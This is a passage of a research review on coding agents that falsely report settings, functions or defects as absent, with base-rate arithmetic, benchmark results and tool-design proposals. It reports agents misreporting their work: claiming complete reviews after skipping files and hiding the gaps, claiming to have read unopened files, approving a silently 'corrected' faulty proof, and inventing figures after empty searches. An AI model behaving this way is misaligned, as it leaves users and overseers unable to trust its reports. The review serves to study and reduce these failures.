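Part of the theory also explains why a model might invent a setting called `retry_limit`, but not why it would deny that a retry setting exists. Kalai and colleagues argue that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text, already produces errors on facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training text, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026)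 contrasts such one-off facts with regularities such as grammar, which models can learn without these errors. The names of settings in a private project are an extreme case, since they may not appear in the training text at all.

Rewarding a model for guessing does not determine what it will guess. If a test question is "Which setting limits retries?", the correct answer is usually a name, so the best guess is a name. "There is no such setting" is a good guess only if it is true for enough of the test's questions, or if a search that found nothing has made it likely.

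An agent can also look things up, which the student in the exam cannot do. Another search raises its chance of being right, so a test that rewards only correct answers should encourage the agent to search again before saying that something does not exist. Such a test would encourage an early denial mainly when searching has a drawback, such as using up a limited number of steps.

CROWN-QA suggests that unwillingness to say "unknown" is not the whole problem. Its prompts offered "unknown" as one of two valid answers, and the cautious version told models to choose it when in doubt. Gemma still answered "no" whenever the source only implied that it was incomplete, apparently because the model missed the implication. With the same cautious prompt, Gemma got 86.6% of pairs right when the text stated the coverage outright. The incentive account doesn't easily explain this difference, even if a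 short instruction can't undo a habit from training.

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) looks for the cause of guessing in a mechanism inside the model that determines whether it answers or abstains. Such a mechanism would be compatible with the incentive account, since training could have shaped it.

Researchers could test whether incentives explain false denials by changing the stated penalty for a wrong answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) did this with mathematics, medical and science questions, giving 11 frontier models prompts with penalties of up to 100 points. At a 100-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. A version for code would ask whether functions exist and vary both the penalty and how much of the code the search covers. If higher penalties reduced false denials after partial searches but did not reduce justified denials after complete ones,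 incentives would be a large part of the cause. If models denied just as often at every penalty, either they misjudge what their searches covered or the habit is too strong for a prompt to change.

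## How often agents wrongly report that something is absent

Two different rates measure how often agents wrongly report that something is absent. The false denial rate is the share of existing things that an agent says do not exist. A developer would use it to compare two agents on the same questions. The false share of denials is the share of the agent's denials that are wrong, which is the rate a user needs after reading "the project has no such setting".

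### Why rare errors can still spoil most denials

Suppose an agent wrongly reports 5% of existing items as absent and correctly reports 90% of missing items as absent. The table shows the results for 2,000 questions, depending on how many of the items users ask about exist.

| Things asked about that exist | False denials | Correct denials | Share of denials that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 900 | 5% |
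| 80% | 80 | 360 | 18% |
| 95% | 95 | 90 | 51% |

The agent is equally accurate in every row. In the last row, false denials outnumber correct ones only because so few of the things are missing. If *f* is the false denial rate, *c* the rate of correct denials and *p* the proportion of things that exist:

**false share of denials = *fp* / (*fp* + *c*(1 − *p*))**

Nobody seems to have measured *p* for coding agents. Users probably ask mostly about things they have some reason to expect, such as a setting they remember or a function a colleague mentioned, so the lower rows may be more realistic. To bring the false share below 10% in the last row, the agent would have to cut its false denial rate from 5% to about 0.5%.

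The top row resembles a test with equal numbers of existing and missing things. An agent could do well on such a test, with only 5% of its denials false, and still be wrong in half of the denials its users read.

### What studies of real sessions count

As of December 2026, no published benchmark appears to measure either rate for coding agents, though a search could easily miss one that uses other terms for the error. Researchers have counted broader kinds of error that include some false absence claims, but have not counted those claims separately.

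*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. The category closest to false reports of absence is "wrong project diagnosis", which covers misreading the code or the state of the system. It accounts for 11.56% of the episodes, and in 41% of those the agent had acted before gathering enough information.

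Some errors that look like false denials are classified as violations of the developer's instructions. For example, agents with outdated knowledge refused to use `gpt-oss:20b`, an AI model that was available. Others declined to take a screenshot although they had Playwright, a tool that controls a web browser. Even a separate category for false denials would have undercounted them, because developers don't object to false denials they believe.

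Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, avoided that problem by checking a random sample of 435 work reports against the agents' own records. They found that 162 reports (37.24%) made at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. But they did not include a separate type for false claims of absence among their eleven error types, which they based on 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them. The largest type, overstated completeness (110 claims), includes saying that a problem is completely gone when an instance of it remains.

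Two cases that Yang and colleagues put under other labels include false or unsupported claims that something was absent. In one, an agent ran Biome, a program that checks code for errors, but kept only the output lines containing "Checked". It then reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error. In the other, an agent explained a missing message by saying that a tool called Fractor does not print "Fractor is done!" in a dry run (a trial run that changes nothing). The user then showed output from a dry run that contained the message. Yang and colleagues also left out general explanations of how a tool works, so their sample could exclude an answer such as "this library has no retry option".

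AI companies also count false claims of success. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models, which describe the models' safety tests, score "false completion claims". OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success". An agent could do well on both measures and still often wrongly report that functions don't exist.

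Bug reports can't supply a rate either, because nobody knows how many sessions produced no report. They do show what a wrong assumption can cost. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, confirmed 547 safety failures among 16,586 reports about AI coding tools. In one, a developer asked Claude Code to set up services on Microsoft Azure. The agent did not check which services the developer already had, created duplicates and chose an expensive database. The developer noticed six months later, when a bill arrived for $2,400 instead of about $30.

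Security warnings can also rest on false absence claims. For example, a warning about a memory leak implies that no code releases a piece of memory, which is false if another function releases it. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, classified the causes of 5,896 false warnings from tools that included Claude Code and Codex. In 861 cases (15%), the tool had not followed the code far enough from one function into another. That total combines coding agents with conventional tools, and not every such warning concerns something missing, so it shows a likely source of false absence claims but doesn't measure how often they occur.

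### Empty results from misunderstood queries

The closest measurement comes from *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which studies agents that search commercial databases, not code. The searches fail silently because an API returns no results for a query it cannot interpret.

Their example is a service for finding people by job and employer. A search for `vp` at companies of a certain size returns 28,417 people. The same search with `vice_president` returns no people and no error message. An agent could easily conclude that these companies have no vice presidents.

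The researchers gave twelve models ordinary questions and sent the models' queries to the live services. The most troublesome filter selected people by department, and all 88 attempts to use it failed. Its description gave only one accepted term, "executive", as an example. The service accepted 18 terms, including `hr` and `it`, but returned nothing for reasonable guesses such as `engineering`, `security` and `finance`. For two other filters, whose descriptions listed all the accepted terms, the models chose correctly 88–91% of the time.

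To find out what a user would hear, Li and colleagues returned each response to the model and let it search again, for up to four turns. Of 192 such runs, 94 ended with zero results. Another model then classified the final answers:

- 41% told the user that no such people existed, or that the number was zero. Most of these answers (28% of the 94) contained no hedge.
- 12% gave an invented figure. One answer was that "5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies", although the search had returned nothing.

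Models tried another term before answering in only 11 of the 94 runs, and found no results in any of those 11. Models looking for information security staff tried "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec", but the term the service accepted was `it`. In another run, the model removed the filter and got 42,619,384 results, which didn't answer the question either.

The models differed widely, which the averages do not show. One model reported that something was absent in 9 of its 10 runs, never with a hedge, and some of its answers were just "0". Another invented a figure in 8 runs, which accounts for most of the invented figures in the study.

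In control runs, where the queries used accepted terms and returned real results, the models did not claim that anything was absent. This suggests that the empty results caused the false claims. But the controls did not test how the models respond when a search correctly finds nothing, so the study can't show what share of their claims of absence would be false.

More than half of the answers hedged in some way, and Li and colleagues say their data do not support the view that agents blindly report false negatives. They also point out that a hedge leaves the problem to the user, who knows less about the search than the agent does.

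The sample is small. Even if the 94 runs were independent, the true rate of false negatives could be anywhere from about 32% to 52%. They were not fully independent, since the models often sent identical queries.

The failures also stopped when the models knew which terms the API accepted. When the researchers listed the department names in the part of the API's description that software can check, failed queries fell from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89. These figures count queries rather than false statements, but an agent that gets the right results has no empty result to misread. Tests on two other companies' APIs also produced no false empty results in 355 tool calls. For one of these APIs, the models needed only standard language codes such as `en`, which they already knew.

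The researchers have a commercial interest in this work because they are affiliated with the organisation that runs Monid, the platform through which they reached the services. Monid sells access to many companies' APIs. The researchers disclose their affiliation and argue that the results reflect badly on the companies whose APIs Monid offers. But in another part of the study, Monid's own checks caught 110 of 111 invalid values and returned a clear error, which is good publicity for the platform. The researchers have released the transcripts and an identifier for every call, so others can check the results.

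The 41% applies only after a search has wrongly come back empty, so it is not a false denial rate for all questions. If a coding agent's searches miss 10% of the existing things that users ask about, and the agent denies 41% of those, its false denial rate would be about 4%. If 95% of the things users ask about exist, and the agent also correctly denies 90% of those that don't, about 46% of its denials would be false.

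The 10% is an assumption, and the 41% may not apply to code. A coding agent can often list a folder or open a file after a failed search, while the agents in this study had only the one search. But programmers choose names more freely than a database company chooses department labels, and no description lists those names.

### Reviews of files that the agent never opened

An agent can also claim that something is absent from files it has not searched. In the security audit mentioned earlier, the agent had opened only 41 of 100 files. If an agent reports "I found no other serious problems" after such an audit, readers will normally assume this includes the other 59. The claim can be false even if the agent understood everything it read.

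*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* measures how often agents leave such gaps and whether they admit them. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five review tasks:

| Task | Files | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
| Review of cloud infrastructure settings | 100 | 1 |
| Decision on whether to release a payments service | 221 | 4 |
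| Check of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 |
| Plan for a software team's next weeks of work | 519 | 3 |

The researchers ran twelve models 20 times on each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs. The agents ran in ordinary coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex, and had instructions to state how they had chosen what to review.

Limited context can't explain why agents skipped files, because the whole security audit was 17,381 tokens long, or 3.5% of the smallest context window among the eight proprietary models. The count was also lenient. A file counted as covered if the agent had seen a single line that occurs in no other file, and files that a subagent read counted too.

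Even so, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs. The last three columns below show what they reported in those runs.

| Model | Runs that missed a file | Claimed a complete review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 51.7% | 13.3% | 35.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% |
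| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| All twelve models | 67.9% | 52.8% | 27.5% | 19.6% |

Agents that had seen less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had seen nearly all of it.

These gaps can have serious consequences. The planted defects included a billing service that stored and returned full payment card numbers, and a backup job that reported success while failing. The researchers checked in advance that a model shown only the relevant files would report each defect.

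| What the agent had done | Planted defects it missed |
|---|---|
| Saw at least one line of every file | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and did not mention it | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 58.2% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 76.8% |

The agents that admitted a gap in their review missed the most defects, but their readers knew that the review was incomplete. The agents in the two groups that concealed a gap missed 993 of 1,887 planted defects (53%), and a reader who took their reports as complete would have been wrong about those defects.

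That 53% is still not a rate of false absence claims, because the benchmark records whether a report mentions a defect, and a report can omit one without saying that there are no others. In the release task, though, omitting a serious defect comes close to denying it, because advice to release the software implies that there is no serious reason not to.

The results can also be used to estimate how much a report of "no such problem" should lower the probability that the problem exists. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time if they had read all the lines needed to identify it, but only 1.8% of the time otherwise. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a service has a certain serious defect, which is equally likely to be in any of 100 files. An agent that reads 41 of the files in full would have about a 35% chance of finding the defect if it exists (0.41 × 0.832 + 0.59 × 0.018). If the agent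 reports nothing, the formula for empty results lowers the probability that the defect exists only from 60% to 49%. If the agent had read every file, the probability would have fallen to 20%.

There is considerable doubt about an agent's claim that something is absent even after the agent has read the whole file, partly because agents sometimes see what they expect to see. In a separate check, the researchers gave a model a single proof with a faulty step. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change, then approved the proof. It also said that every step had a justification, when the faulty step was the only one without any, and so falsely claimed that unjustified steps were absent from a file it had open.

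Dividing the work among subagents helped with coverage but not with candour. In a further 1,200 runs with six models, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents:

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Runs that missed a file | 57% | 32.5% |
| Of those, runs that concealed the gap | 80.7% | 93.8% |

The share of all runs whose reports concealed a gap fell from about 46% to 31%, because fewer runs had a gap to conceal. But when an agent with subagents did miss files, it almost never said so. The main agent may not have known, since it sees only what its subagents report.

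These rates probably exaggerate how often agents do this in everyday work. The researchers designed the tasks to be demanding, and found that simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison against Anthropic's models. Reviewing a whole project also differs from answering a question about one setting, which doesn't require an agent to open every file.

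### When the thing really does not exist

The share of denials that are false also depends on how often agents correctly report that something is missing, which models often fail to do. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open-weight models 270 impossible programming requests. Some were mathematically impossible, and others named a package or feature that does not exist.

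The right response was to say so, but the models did this only 31% of the time. In 54% of cases they either wrote code that relied on something invented or made a false claim about what it did. The remaining 15% were other acceptable answers, such as correcting a misspelled package name.

One request was for help with `dotenv-vault-lite`, a nonexistent JavaScript package supposedly for loading settings from a file. DeepSeek-V3.2 responded with installation instructions, a list of options and a security tip. In total, 16 of the 17 models treated the package as real. Overall, the models invented details for 94% of nonexistent JavaScript packages with plausible names, but for only 14% of misspelled names of real packages.

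The study also comes closest to measuring a false denial rate for software. Dasu and colleagues made some of the requests possible, for instance by replacing an invented package with a real one. The models wrongly refused only 1 of 1,547 such requests. If 95% of requests were possible and models refused 31% of the impossible ones, about 4% of their refusals would be wrong, far below the 51% in the first example.

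That estimate rests on a single wrongful refusal, so the true figure could easily be several times higher. The models also had no search tools, so they never had to interpret an empty result. Some of the possible requests did not name a package, and the study did not set out to test packages newer than the models' training data, where denials from memory are most likely.

In Kim and colleagues' test of academic references, by contrast, models wrongly flagged 5.0–70.2% of real papers as fake. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest rate, yet it also invented details for every nonexistent JavaScript and Rust package in Dasu and colleagues' test. It accepted almost any package when asked to use one, but rejected most real papers when asked whether they were genuine. A model's false denial rate for one kind of request may therefore be a poor guide to its rate for another.

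Smaller differences in wording also matter. In Dasu and colleagues' study, models invented answers to 64% of impossible requests that sounded like routine documentation work, compared with 43% when the user claimed to be learning the language. A coding agent working from a task list might therefore say that something doesn't exist less often than one answering questions, whether or not it does.

Coding agents with access to a project's files may recognise missing things more often than these models did. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) describes trials in which the researchers removed information an agent needed for its task. Claude Opus reported the missing file in all eight trials, Claude Fable stopped and said it could not continue in six of eight, and Claude Haiku wrote a replacement file with invented contents in three of eight. There were too few trials for the percentages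 to mean much, but the choice of model clearly matters. The trials also do not show whether the models that report missing files most reliably are more likely to wrongly report that existing files are missing.

### What a direct measurement would need

A benchmark could answer that question only by asking the same agents about both things that exist and things that don't. Min and colleagues' paired questions similarly balance the two possible errors, but they involve no searching.

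*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) proposes scoring an agent's search as well as its answer. Its questions about absence concern events in an organisation, such as whether anyone wrote a report after an incident. For each question, the benchmark records where an agent should look before it can say no. The answer counts for 30% of the score and the search for 70%, so an agent that correctly answers "no" without looking anywhere relevant would score about 0.3 out of 1.

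A version for code could include questions about functions, settings and package versions, with some of them hidden from the usual search, for example in an ignored folder. Comparing results with and without such obstacles would show how many false denials come from the search tools and how many from the model. The benchmark would also have to check the code agents write, because the agents in Ma and colleagues' tests rewrote existing functions without stating that the functions were missing.

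Even then, the benchmark would measure only the false denial rate and the rate of correct denials. To find what share of denials are false in practice, researchers would also need to know how often the things users ask about exist. They could estimate this by randomly sampling questions from records of real sessions and checking each against the project as it was at the time.

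## Whether absence claims escape checking, and why

The harm a coding agent's mistake does depends partly on whether anything catches it in time. Before software teams release code, type checkers look for inconsistencies without running it, tests run parts of it and compare the results with the expected ones, and reviewers read the changes. These checks catch many invented names but seem much less likely to catch false absence claims. No published study appears to have compared how often they catch each error in code.

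### An invented function and a denied one

Suppose a project has a function called `read_timestamp` that turns text into a date, and two agents each need to do this for a new report. The first assumes the project has a function called `parse_date` and calls it. The second decides the project has no function for reading dates, so it writes one named `parse_date` and calls it. Both agents have added the same call, but only the second agent's call refers to a function that exists.

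| Check | First agent: calls a function that doesn't exist | Second agent: rewrites a function that does exist |
|---|---|---|
| Type checker | Often reports an unknown name | Has nothing to report |
| Tests | Fail if they reach the call | Pass if the new function works |
| Review | The reviewer can look up the name | The reviewer has to know or find `read_timestamp` |
| Production | The report crashes | The report works, but the project now has two date functions |

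*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that a check grounded in the real environment would immediately catch the first agent's error, a call to a nonexistent API. The error gets through only if the check makes the same false assumption or doesn't cover that call. For example, a test that replaces the missing function with a stand-in would pass.

The second agent has also made a false assumption, but its code doesn't depend on the assumption. `parse_date` works whether or not `read_timestamp` exists, so running the code can't reveal the mistake.

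Type checkers miss many invented names too. Miranda-Pena and colleagues ran two Python checkers, Mypy and Pyright, on code six models wrote for three benchmarks. Pyright, usually the better of the two, flagged 14–85% of the cases where a model used a nonexistent library feature. For GPT-4's code, it flagged 84% on one benchmark and 24% on another.

The researchers also examined 600 of these failures by hand and estimated that checkers of this kind could catch at most 48.5–77% of them, depending on the benchmark. One reason is that a Python checker often can't determine what kind of data a variable will hold. In practice, the two checkers together identified the right problem in only 4.0–37.6% of the sample.

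Running the code exposed every case in the study, because the researchers counted a feature as invented only if the code failed with one of four types of error. They would have missed an invented name on a line that never ran. Some of the errors came from unclear tasks or faulty tests, and the models included GPT-3.5 and Claude 3, so the percentages may not hold for current agents. But whichever model wrote the code, a call to a missing function fails when the program reaches it.

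The nearest equivalent for the second agent's error is a clone detector, a program that looks for duplicated code. Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026) note in *More Code, Less Reuse* that existing detectors often miss functions that do the same job but are written differently. An agent that has never seen `read_timestamp` is likely to write that kind of duplicate.

### Duplicates that pass the tests

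The best evidence that tests overlook duplicates comes from RepoReuse, a benchmark of 75 task chains that Ma and colleagues used to test whether agents reuse existing code. Each task starts a new agent session in the folder that the previous session left. Hidden tests then compare the results of the agent's code with the reference solution's. The researchers deleted the repositories' own tests and version history beforehand so agents couldn't find the functions there.

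By the fifth task, agents read far less of the relevant repository code, and 50.8% of the chains contained a rewritten function, up from 13.8% after the first task. The share of tests passed barely changed. A test that checks whether a date is correct gives the same result whether the agent called `read_timestamp` or wrote a new version of it. Any tests of `read_timestamp` itself also still pass, because the original is unchanged.

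The rise to 50.8% doesn't by itself show that agents duplicate more code as a project goes on, because a chain with one duplicate still counts in every later task. If each task independently had a 13.8% chance of adding a duplicate, about 52% of chains would contain one by the fifth task (1 − 0.862⁵).

The count also leaves out many duplicates. A function counts as rewritten only if it calls at least three other functions and the agent called at least 80% of those but not the function itself. A short date function that calls no others would therefore never count, even if the agent rewrote it.

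In a further experiment, Ma and colleagues varied what the instructions told one agent, Qwen3.7-plus in the OpenCode harness, about the functions it had written in earlier tasks:

| What the instructions included | Own earlier functions reused | Chains with a rewritten function by task 5 | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.0% | 89.3% | 72.4% |
| Names, inputs and behaviour, with encouragement to reuse them | 67.8% | 69.3% | 71.9% |
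| The full code | 29.2% | 94.7% | 70.2% |

The share of tests passed differed by only about two percentage points between these conditions, while the share of chains with duplicates differed by 25 points. Someone who saw only the test results would have thought the three versions of the project were equally good.

DeepSeek-v4.1-flash reused the most code and passed about 91% of the tests, while Qwen3.7-plus reused the least repository code and passed about 71–72%. A low pass rate may therefore be a sign that an agent overlooks existing code, but it doesn't show where the duplicates are.

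RepoReuse doesn't show how many of the duplicates agents wrote because they believed no such function existed. Agents also bypassed functions that they had written themselves and had just read. They reused 83.9% of these functions in the second task and 69.1% in the fifth. In the experiment above, the agent duplicated most when it could see the full code. Rewriting may have been easier, or the agent may have treated the code as an example to imitate.

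An agent that hasn't read a function may still know it exists. By the fifth task, agents read far less of the repository, but their reuse of its functions changed by only −9.2 to +2.6 percentage points, depending on the model and harness. Ma and colleagues suggest that agents had seen calls to these functions in their own earlier code. The benchmark covers only five Python libraries, so the rates may differ in other languages and kinds of software.

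### What a reviewer can see

A reviewer might notice a duplicate that the tests missed. Huang and colleagues looked for signs of this in pull requests. In crewAI, an open-source project, they measured how closely each pull request's new functions resembled existing ones. The average similarity score was 0.287 for agents' pull requests and 0.153 for people's. But across a larger set of Python projects, reviewers' comments on agents' work contained less anger and disgust than those on people's work.

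Huang and colleagues conclude that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less watchful. Tone is weak evidence for this, because a reviewer can point out a duplicate politely. The similarity scores also don't confirm that any function was a needless copy.

A reviewer may miss a duplicate because the pull request shows `parse_date`, which looks fine, but not `read_timestamp`, the function it duplicates. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a similar difficulty in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*. They planted errors in answer keys, such as a list of all the words in a set that contain a double letter, and asked language models to review the keys. The models detected wrongly included entries 6–7 times as often as missing ones.

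That ratio somewhat overstates the difference, because the models also raised false alarms about correct keys. For lists with a mechanical rule, subtracting the false alarms leaves a detection rate of about 30 percentage points for extra entries and 9 for missing ones. The second figure is small enough to be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues' explanation is that a reviewer can challenge an entry on the list but has to think of a missing one, which is the same work as writing the list. A reviewer of `parse_date` likewise has to find the existing function, which is the task the agent failed.

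*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found the same pattern in clinical notes, but the pattern may not extend to people. Fox and colleagues cite a study of messages to patients in which doctors caught about a quarter to a third of both omissions and other errors. Among language models, the pattern depends on how they check. One simple checker, which listed every fact in the consultation and looked for each in the note, did better on omissions than on added or altered facts. For code, a reviewing agent could list the project's functions and compare each new function with them.

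Another test of language models as reviewers, *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), planted 100 errors in research papers. All the systems struggled with errors of omission. The test did not measure how often they reported errors that weren't there, so a system could have scored well by flagging everything as an error.

These studies concern things missing from a text, so they are most relevant to silent duplicates. A stated denial, such as "this project has no function for reading dates", gives a reviewer a sentence to question and something to search for, although not where to search. The lack of an object to inspect therefore can't fully explain why a stated denial would escape checking.

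### Why users may accept a stated denial

Checking an absence claim can take much longer than checking a presence claim, which needs only one example. If `read_timestamp` is in just one of 1,000 files, a user who reads them in random order will find it after about 500 on average.

A text search is much quicker than a full search, but if the user searches with the same term and tool as the agent, it will probably miss the function for the same reason. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* found that agents sometimes claim to have read files they never opened, so the agent's report may not help the user choose a better search. The time a full search takes is a good reason to expect users to check fewer denials, but nobody seems to have measured how many they check.

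Users may also accept a denial because they asked about something they didn't know. Someone new to a project may expect it to have a date function without knowing the function's name or location. If the agent says there is none, they can't remember seeing one that would contradict it. This explanation is also supported only by argument. Researchers could test it by giving the same false denial to people who know the project and people who don't, then comparing how many in each group object.

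There is slightly more evidence that errors can survive when agents pass claims to one another or copy them into notes. Krentsel and colleagues argue that adding reviewer agents doesn't help much if they all work from the same documents, because they may accept the same unsupported assumption. This may have happened with `actions/checkout`, where three AI tools accepted a pull request whose description wrongly said version 6 didn't exist.

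RepoReuse also shows that notes can replace searching. When the instructions listed the agent's earlier functions, it opened an average of 13.5 files per task, compared with 27.7 when they listed nothing. It also read 35.1% of the relevant repository functions instead of 55.5%, and reused 50.5% of them instead of 58.9%. The list helped the agent reuse the listed functions but made it overlook others.

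Those notes accurately described existing functions. A false note, such as "this project has no date function", could discourage searching in the same way, but the experiment didn't include any false notes.

### Denials that are easy to refute

Some false denials are corrected quickly because a single counterexample refutes them, and someone already knows one. For example, a developer who wrote `read_timestamp` last week can refute an agent's claim that no such function exists by naming it.

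A narrow claim that something doesn't exist is easy to check with a directory listing or a package registry, even for someone who doesn't know the project. One search can show whether a file mentions a library. A model in *CRJudgeBench* (2026), a test of judging code-review comments, checked a comment about an unused import this way. The person checking still has to look at the right version of the file.

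Automated code review shows many absence claims to developers who can refute them, because the tool comments on their own recent work. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied 31,073 comments by the review agent CodeRabbit, each with a developer's reply. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, discussed 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%.

In one comment, CodeRabbit reported that "no matching handlers or validators were found" for some new types of endpoint (an address where a program receives requests). The developer, who knew the code, corrected the false claim about validators, replying that the function `isValidWSAPI()`, in another file, already handled validation.

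The study doesn't count such comments separately. Of the 17,500 rejections, 43.3% were for false positives, which report problems that don't exist, and 4.7% were for redundant suggestions, which propose something the developers have already done or are already dealing with. Either group could contain false absence claims. The study also has a category for comments about "functional defects", but it combines missing functions with incorrect ones.

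Lin and colleagues attributed 10.3% of the false positives and 38.1% of the redundant suggestions to the agent's limited view of code in other files. Together, that is about 1,090 comments, or 6% of all rejections. False absence claims are probably common among these comments, but the figure isn't a count of such claims, because some of the comments may have been about something else and an agent can also overlook code in the file it is reviewing.

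A comment that correctly calls something missing may still be wrong about whether the code needs it. CodeRabbit once warned that a function used `TIMEOUT_2MIN` and `TimeoutSampler`, but that "neither is imported". The developer answered that the function that used them was gone, so the imports were no longer needed. The imports appear to have been missing, as CodeRabbit claimed, but it was a mistake to treat them as still necessary.

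The rejection rate also doesn't apply to all of CodeRabbit's comments. The researchers included only comments with a reply, about 9% of those collected, and developers may be more likely to reply when they disagree. A language model labelled most of the replies. The data end in September 2025, so newer versions of the tool may do better.

A false review comment is harder to detect than broken code for someone without a developer's knowledge. Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *HalluJudge* that nobody can compile or run a comment to see whether it is true. Their checker uses a language model to judge whether the code change supports each claim in the comment. Its best version scored 0.85 out of 1 on F1, the combined measure that AbsenceBench also uses.

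But this method is poorly suited to absence claims about the rest of a project. A code change can't show that no other file contains a validator, so a checker without access to the other files could reject that claim whether it was true or false.

### Workarounds, duplicates and deletions

A false denial can lead an agent to write a workaround for a problem that a library already handles. Suppose an agent says that a library can't retry failed requests and adds a loop that tries each request three times. If the library already makes three attempts per call, a request that keeps failing goes out nine times. The code passes ordinary tests because a request that succeeds the first time never triggers either the loop or the library's own retries. The extra traffic appears only when a server is failing, which is when it does the most harm.

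Duplicates can also take a long time to cause trouble. If a developer corrects a time-zone error in `read_timestamp`, the same error may remain in `parse_date`. One report then shows the right date and another the wrong one, perhaps months after the agent's mistake. In the Azure case described earlier, the developer took six months to notice the duplicate services.

A false absence claim can produce a much more visible error when it leads someone to delete code. Suppose an agent says that nothing uses a function called `export_pdf`, and the user deletes it. If another file calls the function directly, that call now refers to something that doesn't exist. This is the same kind of error as an invented name, and a type checker or test is just as likely to catch it.

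The deletion can still escape those checks if the program builds the function's name at run time, as in the earlier example with `retry_limit`. The type checker may then find no call to `export_pdf`, and the tests will pass unless one of them exports a PDF. A customer who tries to export one may be the first to discover the mistake. If the only caller is in a separate project that uses this code as a library, every check in the original project could pass even though the deletion has broken the separate project.

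## Search tools that signal a miss

In the running example, the search tool returned only a message that it had found no matches for `retry_limit`. A better tool could return something like this:

```
No matches for "retry_limit" (exact text, case-sensitive)
Searched: 900 files in src/, tests/ and docs/
Skipped:  100 files in config/ (ignored by .gitignore)
Similar names in the searched files: rate_limit, retry_request
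To include the skipped files, set include_ignored to true
This search did not cover the whole project
```

The agent could then repeat the search with the `config` folder included. It would still find nothing, because the setting is called `maxAttempts`, but it would know that the folder exists and might be worth opening. The list of similar names would not help either, since `maxAttempts` is spelled nothing like `retry_limit`. A list of every setting in `config` would be more useful.

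### Errors, hints and notices

A tool that can't use part of a query should return an error. *Opera* (2026) describes a coding agent that ran eight text searches in a row with an option the search command didn't support. Each one came back empty with no error, and after 20 turns the agent still hadn't found the code. It succeeded when a second model monitoring its work suggested a different search command.

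The wording of such an error may matter less than whether the tool returns one at all. In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) gave five OpenAI models tasks in which one tool call failed. When the fault was in the model's own call, such as a missing field or a wrong ID, the models recovered 80–98% of the time, even when the message was only "Operation failed". Stating the cause or suggesting a fix changed these rates by at most four percentage points.

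A bad search filter can be harder to recognise because a value such as `vice_president` looks reasonable. The tool should therefore list the values it accepts. Listing them stopped the failed department queries in SilentProbe.

Hints can do harm if the agent can't follow them. In another of Xu and Wu's tests, where a login had expired, models recovered in 82% of cases when the error message gave only the cause, but in 45% when it also included an instruction to run a terminal command, which they couldn't do. GPT-6 Astra's rate fell from 75% to 6%, although it had a login tool that would have worked. Naming that tool in the message raised the average to 84%. A hint to run ripgrep with `-uu` could likewise stop an agent that has no command line, so the hint in the example names an option of the search tool itself.

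If the tool shortens its output, it should give the total number of matches and a way to get the rest, such as the file path that Claude Code returns with long command output. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a system that adapts its advice on retrieving the rest to what the current agent can do.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) suggests replacing empty output with a sentence such as "(completed with no output)", so that the lack of output never looks like a failure. This works for a command that has nothing to print, but after a search, an agent could take "completed" to mean that the tool had looked everywhere. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) traces one kind of agent failure to a similar message, "Code executed successfully with no output".

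### Failures with and without an error status

Models report a failed tool call much more honestly if the tool marks it as failed. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for made-up company records, such as an account balance. The model had to call a tool that always returned something unusable. The benchmark has 1,024 questions, and the main results cover the 688 for which the tool was supposed to hold the requested value.

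The researchers counted a response as dishonest if it gave a value that the tool's output did not support or invented a reason for not giving one. They also counted reading missing data as zero or "none", which is the closest equivalent to a false absence claim.

| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | error | 0.0% |
| Timeout | error | 0.0% |
| Redacted value | ok | 45.3% |
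| Corrupted value | ok | 23.3% |
| Out-of-date information | ok | 18.6% |
| Data without the requested field | ok | 14.0% |
| Empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| Output cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |

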